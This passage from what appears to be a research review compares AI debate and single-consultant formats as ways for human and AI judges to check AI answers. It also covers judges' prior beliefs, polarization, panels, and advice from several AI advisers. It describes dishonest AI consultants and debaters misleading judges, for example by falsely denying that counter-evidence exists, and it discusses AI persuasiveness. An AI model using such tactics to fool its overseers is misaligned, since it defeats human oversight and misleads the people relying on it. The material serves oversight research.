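Verified quotations keep debaters from inventing evidence. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate.

Genuine quotations can still mislead if one side chooses them all. A judge who suspects this can ask whether anything in the story points the other way, but the consultant can dishonestly say that nothing does. Michael and colleagues' participants included this tip for dishonest consultants in the advice they collected for each role. An honest consultant would often truthfully give the same answer, so the judge learns little from it. Judges advised each other to ask for quotations from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, or even from random places.

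A claim that survives several rounds of debate is more believable because the opponent would want to quote any evidence against it, such as a line in the story that disproved the claim about bounty hunters. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than two debaters combined (402 characters, compared with 362). Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote more because judges give little weight to a consultant's word when nobody can contradict it.

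The judges' mistakes fit this account. Both teams read the cases judges got wrong and recorded the causes, often more than one per case.

| Share of mistakes in which this played a part | Human debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy: judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | 52% | 74% |
| Debate: the side with the right answer used its evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
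| Debate: judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Debate: debaters did not answer each other adequately | 21% | 26% |
| Debate: too confusing even for an attentive judge | 4% | 9% |

The most common problem in consultancy was an uncooperative consultant. In debate, it was an honest debater who overlooked a good quotation. Better debaters should make that mistake less often. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and Michael and colleagues warn that there may be a strong dishonest strategy their debaters never found. Their percentages for these problems come from only about 25 mistakes in each format.

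### Rounds, length and effort

More rounds of debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, the second round of arguments left accuracy almost unchanged. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds with AI judges and found the best results after one or two. Beyond that, weaker judges became less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. In consultancy, AI judges improved with more rounds, perhaps because asking repeated questions made them less inclined to agree with the consultant.

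Human judges may still need at least one exchange. In Michael and colleagues' 2023 study, 25% of the mistaken debate judgments came after a single round, and in another 8% the judge changed sides and stopped before anyone could reply. They suggest requiring another round in both cases. That seems sensible, but they do not report how often judges who stopped this early were right, so it is unclear how much the rule would improve accuracy. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% would have liked more than three rounds.

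Longer arguments can persuade judges without informing them. In the first 2022 experiment, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. AI judges also favoured longer arguments. Khan and colleagues' series of trials with human judges included arguments of about 100 words and of more than 300. Accuracy after debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, so the difference in length does not seem to have mattered much.

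Debate also took judges less effort. When people did the arguing, debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, and 75% of the judges in Khan and colleagues' survey found debates easier to judge. The difference is larger in the 2023 study's scores, which reward judges for reporting their confidence honestly and include a small penalty for each extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. Giving each answer 50% and stopping immediately would score −1, so the consultancy judges would have done better on average with that strategy. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of their low score, and the rest comes from confident mistakes. Even without the penalty, someone who always reports 95% confidence and is right 74% of the time averages −1.18.

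Judges' confidence was more reliable after debates than after consultancies. The calibration error in the 2023 study was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for consultancies, though judges who were more than 90% sure were overconfident in both. In the 2024 study, judges of debates were somewhat underconfident. Judges who read a finished debate were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. This implies that they were right on about 77% of the rest, so a supervisor could send the less certain cases for a second look.

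### Disagreement or evidence?

In the 2024 study, human judges were 18 percentage points more accurate with a consultant than with no help, and another 10 points more accurate with a debate. More than half of the total gain therefore came from hearing about the story at all, without any opponent. That share is approximate because the judges without help answered a different set of questions.

The remaining ten points do not come from seeing more text. In the 2023 study, judges saw 3.5% of the story in an average debate and 5.8% in an average consultancy, so the debate judges did better despite seeing less of the story. Khan and colleagues limited both formats to 900 words. The formats differed in who chose the passages.

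Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the effect of seeing both sides from the effect of replies. They used 433 questions about the same kind of stories, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human judgments.

| What the AI judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
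| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

Debate had a nine-point advantage over a single consultant, and seven of those points appeared before anyone replied. The other two may not come from replies either, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-turn debates. The experiment does not show that replies are useless in general, because the debaters were small models that may have been bad at rebuttal, and an AI judge may use rebuttals differently from a person.

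In the 2022 experiments, quotations from both sides helped people, but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when they read only the debaters' quotations than when they also read the arguments. The arguments seem to have let the debater defending the wrong answer explain away the text. Of the human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

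The opponent is still needed, because the useful quotations came from two parties with opposite aims searching the story. Dewatripont and Tirole similarly argued that two advocates will find evidence that one investigator would miss. But a judge might get most of the benefit from two short statements with quotations, and need a longer exchange only when the two sides dispute what a quoted passage means.

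### Is a consultant who is wrong half the time a fair comparison?

Consultants in these experiments argue for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes them is right half the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat, and Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline for this reason. Michael and colleagues chose the even split to match the even odds of a debate and to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a system learns to sound right whether or not it is.

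The human results from 2023 show roughly how much the choice matters. Judges were right about 60% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, which implies about 88% when the consultant argued for the right one. Suppose those rates, and the 84% for debate, stayed the same however reliable the AI system was.

| Right answers out of 100 | Judge accepts every answer | Judge questions a consultant | Judge hears a debate |
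|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% accuracy, 50 errors accepted | 74% accuracy, 20 errors accepted | 84% accuracy, 8 errors accepted |
| 70 | 70% accuracy, 30 errors accepted | 80% accuracy, 12 errors accepted | 84% accuracy, 5 errors accepted |
| 90 | 90% accuracy, 10 errors accepted | 85% accuracy, 4 errors accepted | 84% accuracy, 2 errors accepted |

When the system is right 90% of the time, debate no longer improves accuracy, and the most accurate of the three policies is to believe the system. With debate, judges still accept the fewest wrong answers, but they also reject about 14 correct ones. In practice, judges would probably question a reliable consultant less, and so catch fewer of its errors than assumed in the table. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer too much to a system when they believe it knows more than they do.

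Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that researchers should let the consultant choose its answer and train it to be as convincing as possible. Suppose a consultant can convince the judge 80% of the time when defending the right answer and 60% of the time when defending the wrong one. If its side is assigned at random, the judge is right 60% of the time. But a consultant that picks the answer it is more likely to defend successfully will always pick the right one, so anyone who adopted its choice would be right every time. Roger gave a 70% chance that a consultant trained this way would beat debate on the QuALITY stories.

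The argument fails on any question where judges are more easily convinced of the wrong answer. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments, replied that this could be common when judges lack expertise. He said he could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept whichever one they heard. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose. Another reply to Roger noted that supervisors would concentrate on cases where the system may be wrong, which would bring the odds back toward even.

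Kenton and colleagues tested both open formats with AI judges, but did not train the consultants to persuade. In open consultancy, the judge was just as convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In open debate, where one debater chose its answer and another opposed it, the judge was slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the choice was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. Someone who wants the most right answers from a good system may therefore not need an opponent, but someone trying to catch its rare errors has more reason to want one.

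### Later tests

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran a small version of the 2024 experiment with 40 questions and GPT-4-Turbo in every role, without selecting for persuasive arguments. The judge was right 82.5% of the time after debates and 40% without help. With a consultant, the judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 32.5% when it defended the wrong one, an average of 65%. Fleming's post gives this average as 57.5%, which does not match the post's counts. The results support the earlier finding for AI judges, but the experiment had no human judges.

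Most of the evidence on human judges who cannot see the text still comes from the studies of 2023 and 2024, whose AI debaters are now far weaker than the strongest models. Arnesen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy held even among the best debaters of 2024. Carro and colleagues ran a larger human study in 2026, with 507 participants, but they hid no text from the judges and chose topics on which many judges started with a mistaken belief.

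Hiding a text is only one way to make debaters know more than the judge. In Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" He noted that this dimension may be different for tasks that require reasoning.

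## Judges who already hold a belief: correction or polarization

The judges in Michael and colleagues' story debates rarely started with an opinion. The official in the flood example may well have one, for instance because she has already told the council that the raised barrier will be high enough. In two recent experiments, people whose first answer was wrong corrected it between a third and a half of the time after an AI debate, and about as often after hearing a single consultant. The main benefit of the second AI system was that fewer judges who were already right changed their minds.

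### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

The worry that disagreement strengthens people's existing beliefs goes back to Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. The students found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. The researchers had swapped the two studies' methods between participants, and students judged the same method sound or flawed depending on whether its result agreed with their view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. The students also reported that reading both studies had strengthened their original view, so the two groups seemed to have moved further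 apart.

An AI debate also gives the judge mixed evidence, so this result would be bad news if it held generally. The finding that people rate such evidence unequally has held up much better than the finding that it moves the two sides further apart. The 1979 students estimated how much their own views had changed, and people may say they feel more certain without having moved. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, again found unequal ratings, but attitudes measured before and after did not show the two sides moving apart. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments, one of them on the death penalty. On average, people moved in the direction of the evidence they received, even if they had started on the other side.

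Judges can weigh arguments with bias and still be corrected. Suppose one official gives "yes" a 60% chance and her colleague gives it 40%. Each counts arguments for the answer they favor at full strength, but cuts the factor by which an opposing argument multiplies the odds by a third. If each debater's argument would triple the odds of its answer at full strength, the officials move apart, to 69% and 31%. Lord and colleagues created roughly this situation by balancing the evidence. But suppose the "no" debater quotes Annex F, which makes that side's argument strong enough to multiply the odds of "no" by 12. The officials then end at 36% and 10%, so both favor "no", the right answer. The first official would have reached 27% if she had weighed the arguments fairly, so her bias reduced the correction without preventing it.

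The gap between the officials grew in this second case too, from 20 points to 26. A researcher who measured only the gap would report polarization, although both officials had moved toward the truth. Whether a judge of AI debates is biased therefore matters less than whether the side with the right answer can make a much stronger case.

### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with opposing views of the pandemic. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could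 cite web sources, including misinformation, but the judges could not open them. Debate and consultancy each lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All judges | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

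Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and sceptics were 5 points more accurate (p = .2). The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = .13). The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change, and debate's overall advantage for human judges ranges from 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

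The comparison somewhat favored debate, because all 68 judges did the consultancies first and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection may account for some of the difference, though the judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate in the debate sessions.

The experiment is also a weaker test of strong beliefs than it appears. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their scepticism cannot explain many of their mistakes. Some claims, such as one about whether men develop more antibodies than women, had little to do with what divided the groups, so a sceptic could change her answer without reconsidering her view of vaccines.

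Debate gave judges a better sense of how much they knew than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies. In both formats, mainstream judges who stuck with a wrong answer became more confident in it, by about 10 points after a debate and 20 points after a consultancy.

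### Hearing the AI's answer first

A judge can also pick up a belief from the AI system itself. Someone who knows that a system is usually right has a reason to believe its answer before checking anything. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports two experiments on this. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or the artificial language Lojban. The AI system's own answer was right 75% of the time.

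In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could then change their answers. Half of them first read two short AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Earlier psychological research had suggested that considering the opposite view reduces confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs.

People who read both arguments deferred less to the AI. Talking to it multiplied their odds of giving its answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for people who had not read the arguments. They were also more accurate when the AI's answer was wrong (p < .001), without being noticeably less accurate when it was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

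The arguments had no clear effect on accuracy. People who read them finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the readers had not improved significantly more from their initial guesses. Either group would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's answer. The readers also had a worse Brier score (0.376 compared with 0.329), because they doubted the AI more and it was right on three questions out of four. An official who wants to catch the AI's rare errors may still accept a worse score. In the conference version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues treat this experiment as preliminary and limit their negative conclusions to simple methods like the ones they tried.

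GPT-3.5 argued inconsistently, which limits what the experiment can show about catching errors. Its original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and the person still ended up with the right one in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model argued for the right answer itself. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. Mistakes would be harder to catch in a stronger model that defended them consistently.

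In the second experiment, nobody argued for the other answer. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an explanation by GPT-4 and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

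Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the later part of the experiment, when people earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that when people confirmed any detail in the AI's explanation, they took it as support for the conclusion. In the flood case, the official might look up how engineers estimate a flood peak, find that the AI had described the method correctly, and trust the 4.1 metres more without having opened Annex F. Confirmation bias may not be the only cause, since the questions were hard and even unbiased research can turn up misleading evidence.

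### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues reported the largest human experiment on prior beliefs and AI debate in October 2026, with 507 participants in five conditions. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered a narrower question, and their general belief suggested one of the answers. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up.

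Participants then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered the narrower question again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three statements of up to 100 words. No text was hidden from the judges, so the debaters' advantage was their greater knowledge.

| | Number of judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
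| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 62% | 70% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20% | 44% | 61 | 70 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy, correct general belief | 48 | 60% | 58% | 58 | 73 |
| Consultancy, mistaken general belief | 32 | 38% | 34% | 57 | 74 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

Judges' accuracy rose significantly after debates (p = .028) but not after consultancies. After correcting for the number of tests, Carro and colleagues found no significant change within either belief group alone. Consultancy raised judges' confidence by 16 points but did not raise their average accuracy.

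The debate judges started below 50% on a question with two answers, as expected from the design, because about half of them held a false general belief that pointed to the false answer. Their accuracy rose by 16 points, but this left them only a little better than guessing. They gave 53 correct answers out of 92 after the debates, and random guessing would produce at least that many about 9% of the time. The consultancy judges started ten points higher, before the two groups had been treated differently, and chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between the groups at the end.

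The changes within the debate group are more convincing. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. Judges who were more confident after the debate were also right more often. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with judges who had read debates before a group discussion, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. High confidence was a much less reliable sign of a right answer than in the 2024 story debates, where judges who were at least 75% sure were right 94% of the time.

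Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done better on the new question too. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the original question before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but 58% was not significantly better than guessing, so the debate may not have helped with the new question.

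### Which judges changed their answers

A group's average accuracy does not show how many judges corrected a mistake and how many abandoned a right answer. The results of Rahman and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues imply the following rates.

| | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Right answers abandoned, debate | Right answers abandoned, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
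| COVID-19, mainstream | 43% | 42% | 13% | 36% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 46% | 49% | 17% | 25% |
| Science, correct general belief | 33% | 53% | 7% | 38% |
| Science, mistaken general belief | 36% | 30% | 22% | 58% |

Some of the percentages for the science questions come from very few judges. The 22%, for example, is two out of nine. Still, both experiments show a similar pattern. Debate corrected about as many mistakes as consultancy, but judges abandoned far fewer right answers under debate.

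People with a mistaken general outlook were also no harder to correct. After debates, sceptics gave up wrong answers as often as mainstream judges did, and people with false beliefs about science did so as often as people with true ones. In the science experiment, people with false beliefs gained more accuracy (24 points compared with 9), mostly because they had more mistakes to correct.

The way consultancy works probably explains the pattern. Half the time, a mistaken judge meets a consultant who argues for the truth unopposed. In the COVID-19 experiment, 75% of judges in that position corrected themselves. Otherwise, the consultant defends the judge's mistake, and only 19% of those judges found the right answer. In a debate, a mistaken judge always hears both the case for the truth and a defence of the mistake, and 45% corrected themselves. Overall, the two formats therefore correct similar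 shares of mistaken judges.

An ordinary AI assistant that tends to agree with its user would put the official in the second position most of the time. If she already wrongly believes that the barrier will be high enough and the assistant supports her, her chance of correcting the mistake might be closer to 19% than to 45%. An opponent would then help by correcting her when she is wrong and protecting her when she is right.

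### Panels of judges

Using several judges might help when one starts with a mistaken belief, but in one study, discussion among judges did not improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then discuss it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and was 62% after the discussion, though average confidence rose by another five points during the discussion.

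Other participants discussed the debate with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the answers. Their accuracy was 50% at the start, 54% after the debate and 57% after the discussion, and none of these changes was significant. Having already seen the debaters disagree, they got no clear benefit from seeing the two models disagree as well.

Results looked better when judges' votes were combined. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put 216 people who had read a debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were significant (p = .028), but after the debate, confidence weighting got only a net two more groups right than a simple majority did, so its advantage is uncertain.

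Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. In the conditions these judges were drawn from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three such judges err independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, very close to what Carro and colleagues found. A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have, so if each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35% of the time.

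When most members of a group held a mistaken general belief, the group's majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. In groups where most members held the correct belief, that figure rose from 67% to 83%. Three officials who all trust the older flood estimate would probably vote for the same wrong answer.

### AI judges with an assigned belief

AI models usually know the facts in these science questions, so Carro and colleagues assigned each model a general belief to test whether debate could change it. They told the model to judge as someone with that belief would, and to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

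| AI judge | Right before and after, given a correct belief | Right before and after, given a mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

GPT-5.2 judges with opposite beliefs moved further apart after the same debates. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same tendency, more clearly when it answered a question about a related claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its mistakes. The models' confidence generally fell even as they moved toward their assigned belief. Human judges with a mistaken belief moved toward the truth on average.

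A lone consultant had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it had been given a correct belief, and rose from 11% to 21% when it had been given a mistaken one. It seems to have followed whichever answer the consultant argued for. In a debate, both answers had an advocate, so the model could find support for the belief it had been given.

It is unclear how much of this resembles human polarization. A model that keeps an assigned belief may only be following the instruction to play a role, and Carro and colleagues note that their instructions may have given the models conflicting aims. Rahman and colleagues got a quite different result when they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These AI judges reached 77–79% accuracy after debates, compared with 70% for both the people they imitated and GPT-4o without a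 persona. But they agreed with their human counterparts' verdicts only about two-thirds of the time, so they were poor substitutes for human judges with those beliefs. All these models are much weaker than the strongest ones available now.

Discussion could make panels of AI judges less accurate when every member was the same model. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Even when the majority started with the correct belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. When agreement was optional, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often if they were right (26%) than if they were wrong (18%).

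Mixed panels did better. With seven judges drawn from several models and given different personal backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during discussion, and outnumbered judges were more likely to change their answer if they were wrong. The experiment varied the models and the backgrounds together, so either could have caused the improvement. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

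### How far one persuasive AI can move people

A judge with only one AI adviser may face a very persuasive one. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, the odds that they moved toward its side were about 80% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

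In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory in a single conversation with each participant who believed it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that opposition usually hardens beliefs.

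The COVID-19 consultants, which each argued alone, also changed many minds. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched about 60% of the time. Judges switched in 75% of cases when the consultant was right, but they also gave up a correct answer in 51% of cases when it was wrong.

### Strong beliefs and the amount of disagreement

None of the AI experiments varied how much disagreement people with strong beliefs encountered. Rahman and colleagues always used three rounds, Carro and colleagues gave each debater three statements, and Recchia and colleagues showed one argument for each answer. Carro and colleagues also deliberately chose topics on which people's beliefs would be weak.

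The closest evidence compares judges by how confident they were at the start. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who were less than 40% confident in a wrong answer corrected it after 62% of debates, compared with 50% for moderately confident judges and 33% for those who were at least 70% confident. The most confident judges corrected 42% of their mistakes after consultancies, but the difference from debate was not significant. Confident judges who started with the right answer abandoned it after 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies.

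People who were sure of a wrong answer were harder to correct, but a third of them changed their minds after three rounds. More rounds might have persuaded some of the others, or given them more arguments for the answer they already preferred. To find out, researchers could assign people who are confidently wrong to debates of one, three or six rounds and record the probability they give each answer after every round.

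## When several advisers disagree

A judge who consults several AI advisers sees how many there are and how evenly they split, as well as what each one argues. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the effects of number and split. On two of its three kinds of question, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one, and five gave no clear further benefit. The more evenly the advisers split, the less willing people were to follow the majority. A near-even split also tended to lower people's confidence, but there is no good evidence that it made their answers worse. Researchers often attribute such results to overload, but the experiments have not shown that overload was the cause.

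### Combining advice from people

Psychologists have long studied how a judge uses advice from one or more people before deciding alone. They often measure how far the judge moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the official first guesses that the flood will peak at 4.0 metres, hears 4.6 from an adviser and settles on 4.2, she has given the advice a weight of one third. Lu, Wang and Yin note in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) that judges use good advice more than bad, but overvalue their own opinions and discount advice that differs greatly from those opinions.

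With two advisers, the official can average their estimates or choose between them. Suppose the true peak is 4.6 metres and the advisers say 4.1 and 4.9. The average, 4.5, is off by 0.1, while either adviser alone is off by at least 0.3. If both are too low, at 4.1 and 4.3, the average is off by 0.4, halfway between their errors. Averaging is therefore never worse than choosing an adviser at random, and it is better when the truth lies between them. Choosing is better only if the official can tell who is more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which people preferred to evaluate the advisers and pick one, but rarely beat a simple average. A yes-or-no question, like the one about the barrier, has no halfway answer, so the official would have to average probabilities or count votes.

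A judge's own opinion can make their final judgment less accurate. Yaniv (2012) had people estimate the calories in foods from other people's estimates. Some knew which food it was and could form their own view first. Those who did not know were less confident but more accurate, because they weighed all the estimates instead of holding on to a view of their own.

People also have to decide which advisers to trust, often without ever learning who was right. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes that people use their own confidence to decide, and trust an adviser who agrees with them when they feel sure. This works if they are usually right when confident, but an official who is sure of the incorrect figure of 4.1 metres would learn to trust the advisers who share her mistake.

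### When the judge asks the questions

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) ran laboratory trials to test whether a judge in a legal dispute learns more by listening to two opposing parties or by questioning them herself. In these trials, one party knew a fact that hurt its own case. Questioning by the judge brought out more of the truth when the opponent had no idea that the fact existed, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a hint of it. An AI debater who has read the whole flood report is in the position of the opponent with a hint, which favours debate. A dispute in which one system has done an analysis that the other has never seen is closer to the case where the opponent had no idea.

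Opposing parties can also make the evidence look more balanced than it is. In an experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), law students investigated a case by buying facts. Those who represented one party searched harder when the early facts went against their client, so the facts the judge heard were more favorable to the weaker side than the full set. Similarly, the official could conclude from two equally long lists of quotations that the report is inconclusive.

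### Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 260 of them took part in the experiment on panel size. Each person answered 50 questions of one of three kinds: whether someone in 1990s US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered alone, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers in turn, and could then change their answer.

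The advisers were decision trees, simple statistical models that make predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each was right on 35 of the 50 questions. GPT-4o turned each tree's three main reasons into a short explanation. People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

On the income questions, average accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three (p = .012). On the dating questions, median accuracy was 64% with one and 68% with three (p = .002). Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending questions. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the difference on the dating questions was close to significant (p = .064).

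Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that there is an optimal panel size, but they report no significant difference between three advisers and five, so the benefit could either level off or decline after three. The gains were also small. Anyone who always accepted a single adviser's answer would have scored 70%, but on the dating questions most people with one adviser scored lower than that.

The study was partly about pressure to conform, and participants reported little of it. On average, they rated the pressure they felt from the AI between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no significant difference between panel sizes. People who felt more pressure switched to the AI's answer more often in only one of the nine groups, which could easily be chance. Some participants did describe pressure in written comments, including one who felt obliged to go along with the majority. In a second experiment,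 88 people received advice from panels of three whose members had names, faces and a conversational tone. They were no more accurate than people with the plain panels, and no more inclined to follow the majority.

### One dissenter or a near-even split

The panel's split mattered more than its size. The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer after first giving the opposite one.

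| How the advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one of five advisers dissented, people were significantly less likely to change their answers on the reoffending and dating questions. A second dissenter made them even less likely to change their answers on all three tasks. Changing less often helped people whose first answer was right and hurt those whose first answer was wrong. The next table gives the range across the three tasks for panels of five.

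| How the advisers split | Corrected a wrong answer when the majority was right | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 63–99% | 20–58% |
| 4 to 1 | 35–80% | 50–62% |
| 3 to 2 | 22–31% | 67–84% |

The difference in the last column was significant only for the income task, probably because five advisers seldom agreed on a wrong answer. In panels of three, one dissenter had both effects on every task.

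Dissent therefore made people more independent, but not clearly better at telling when the majority was wrong. On the reoffending questions, people who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed, but 37% when one dissented. Many of them apparently took the lone dissenter as a reason to keep a wrong answer.

People's accuracy rose after they read the advice when five advisers split four to one, but not significantly when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that wide disagreement caused confusion and undermined good decisions. But they tested each change separately and did not test whether the two differed. They also did not assign the splits, which arose wherever the advisers disagreed. The questions that split the advisers three to two were probably harder, and people would have gained less from any advice on them.

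A three-to-two split is also weak evidence. If the advisers err independently, the strength of the evidence depends only on the size of the majority's lead, as with critics who object or approve. When each adviser is right 70% of the time, a majority that leads by one vote is right 70% of the time, one that leads by three is right 93% of the time, and one that leads by five is right 99% of the time. If a person whose own answers are right 64% of the time disagrees with the majority, the majority is right 88% of the time when it leads four to one, but only 57% of the time when it leads three to two. Someone who ignores a three-to-two majority therefore loses little accuracy, whether or not the disagreement was confusing. The trees learned from the same data, so their errors were not fully independent, and the true figures for large majorities are probably lower.

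The same calculation gives two-to-one and three-to-two majorities equal weight. Yet people's accuracy rose on all three tasks after two-to-one splits, and they switched answers somewhat more often than after three-to-two splits. This is the study's best hint that extra advisers can make advice less helpful even when their opinions cancel out. But the two kinds of split involved different people and partly different questions, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not test the difference.

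### When a second adviser contradicts the first

Lu and colleagues studied the smallest possible panel, with two advisers. In their first experiment, 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. Some people also saw a second opinion from another crowd worker. These second opinions agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the condition.

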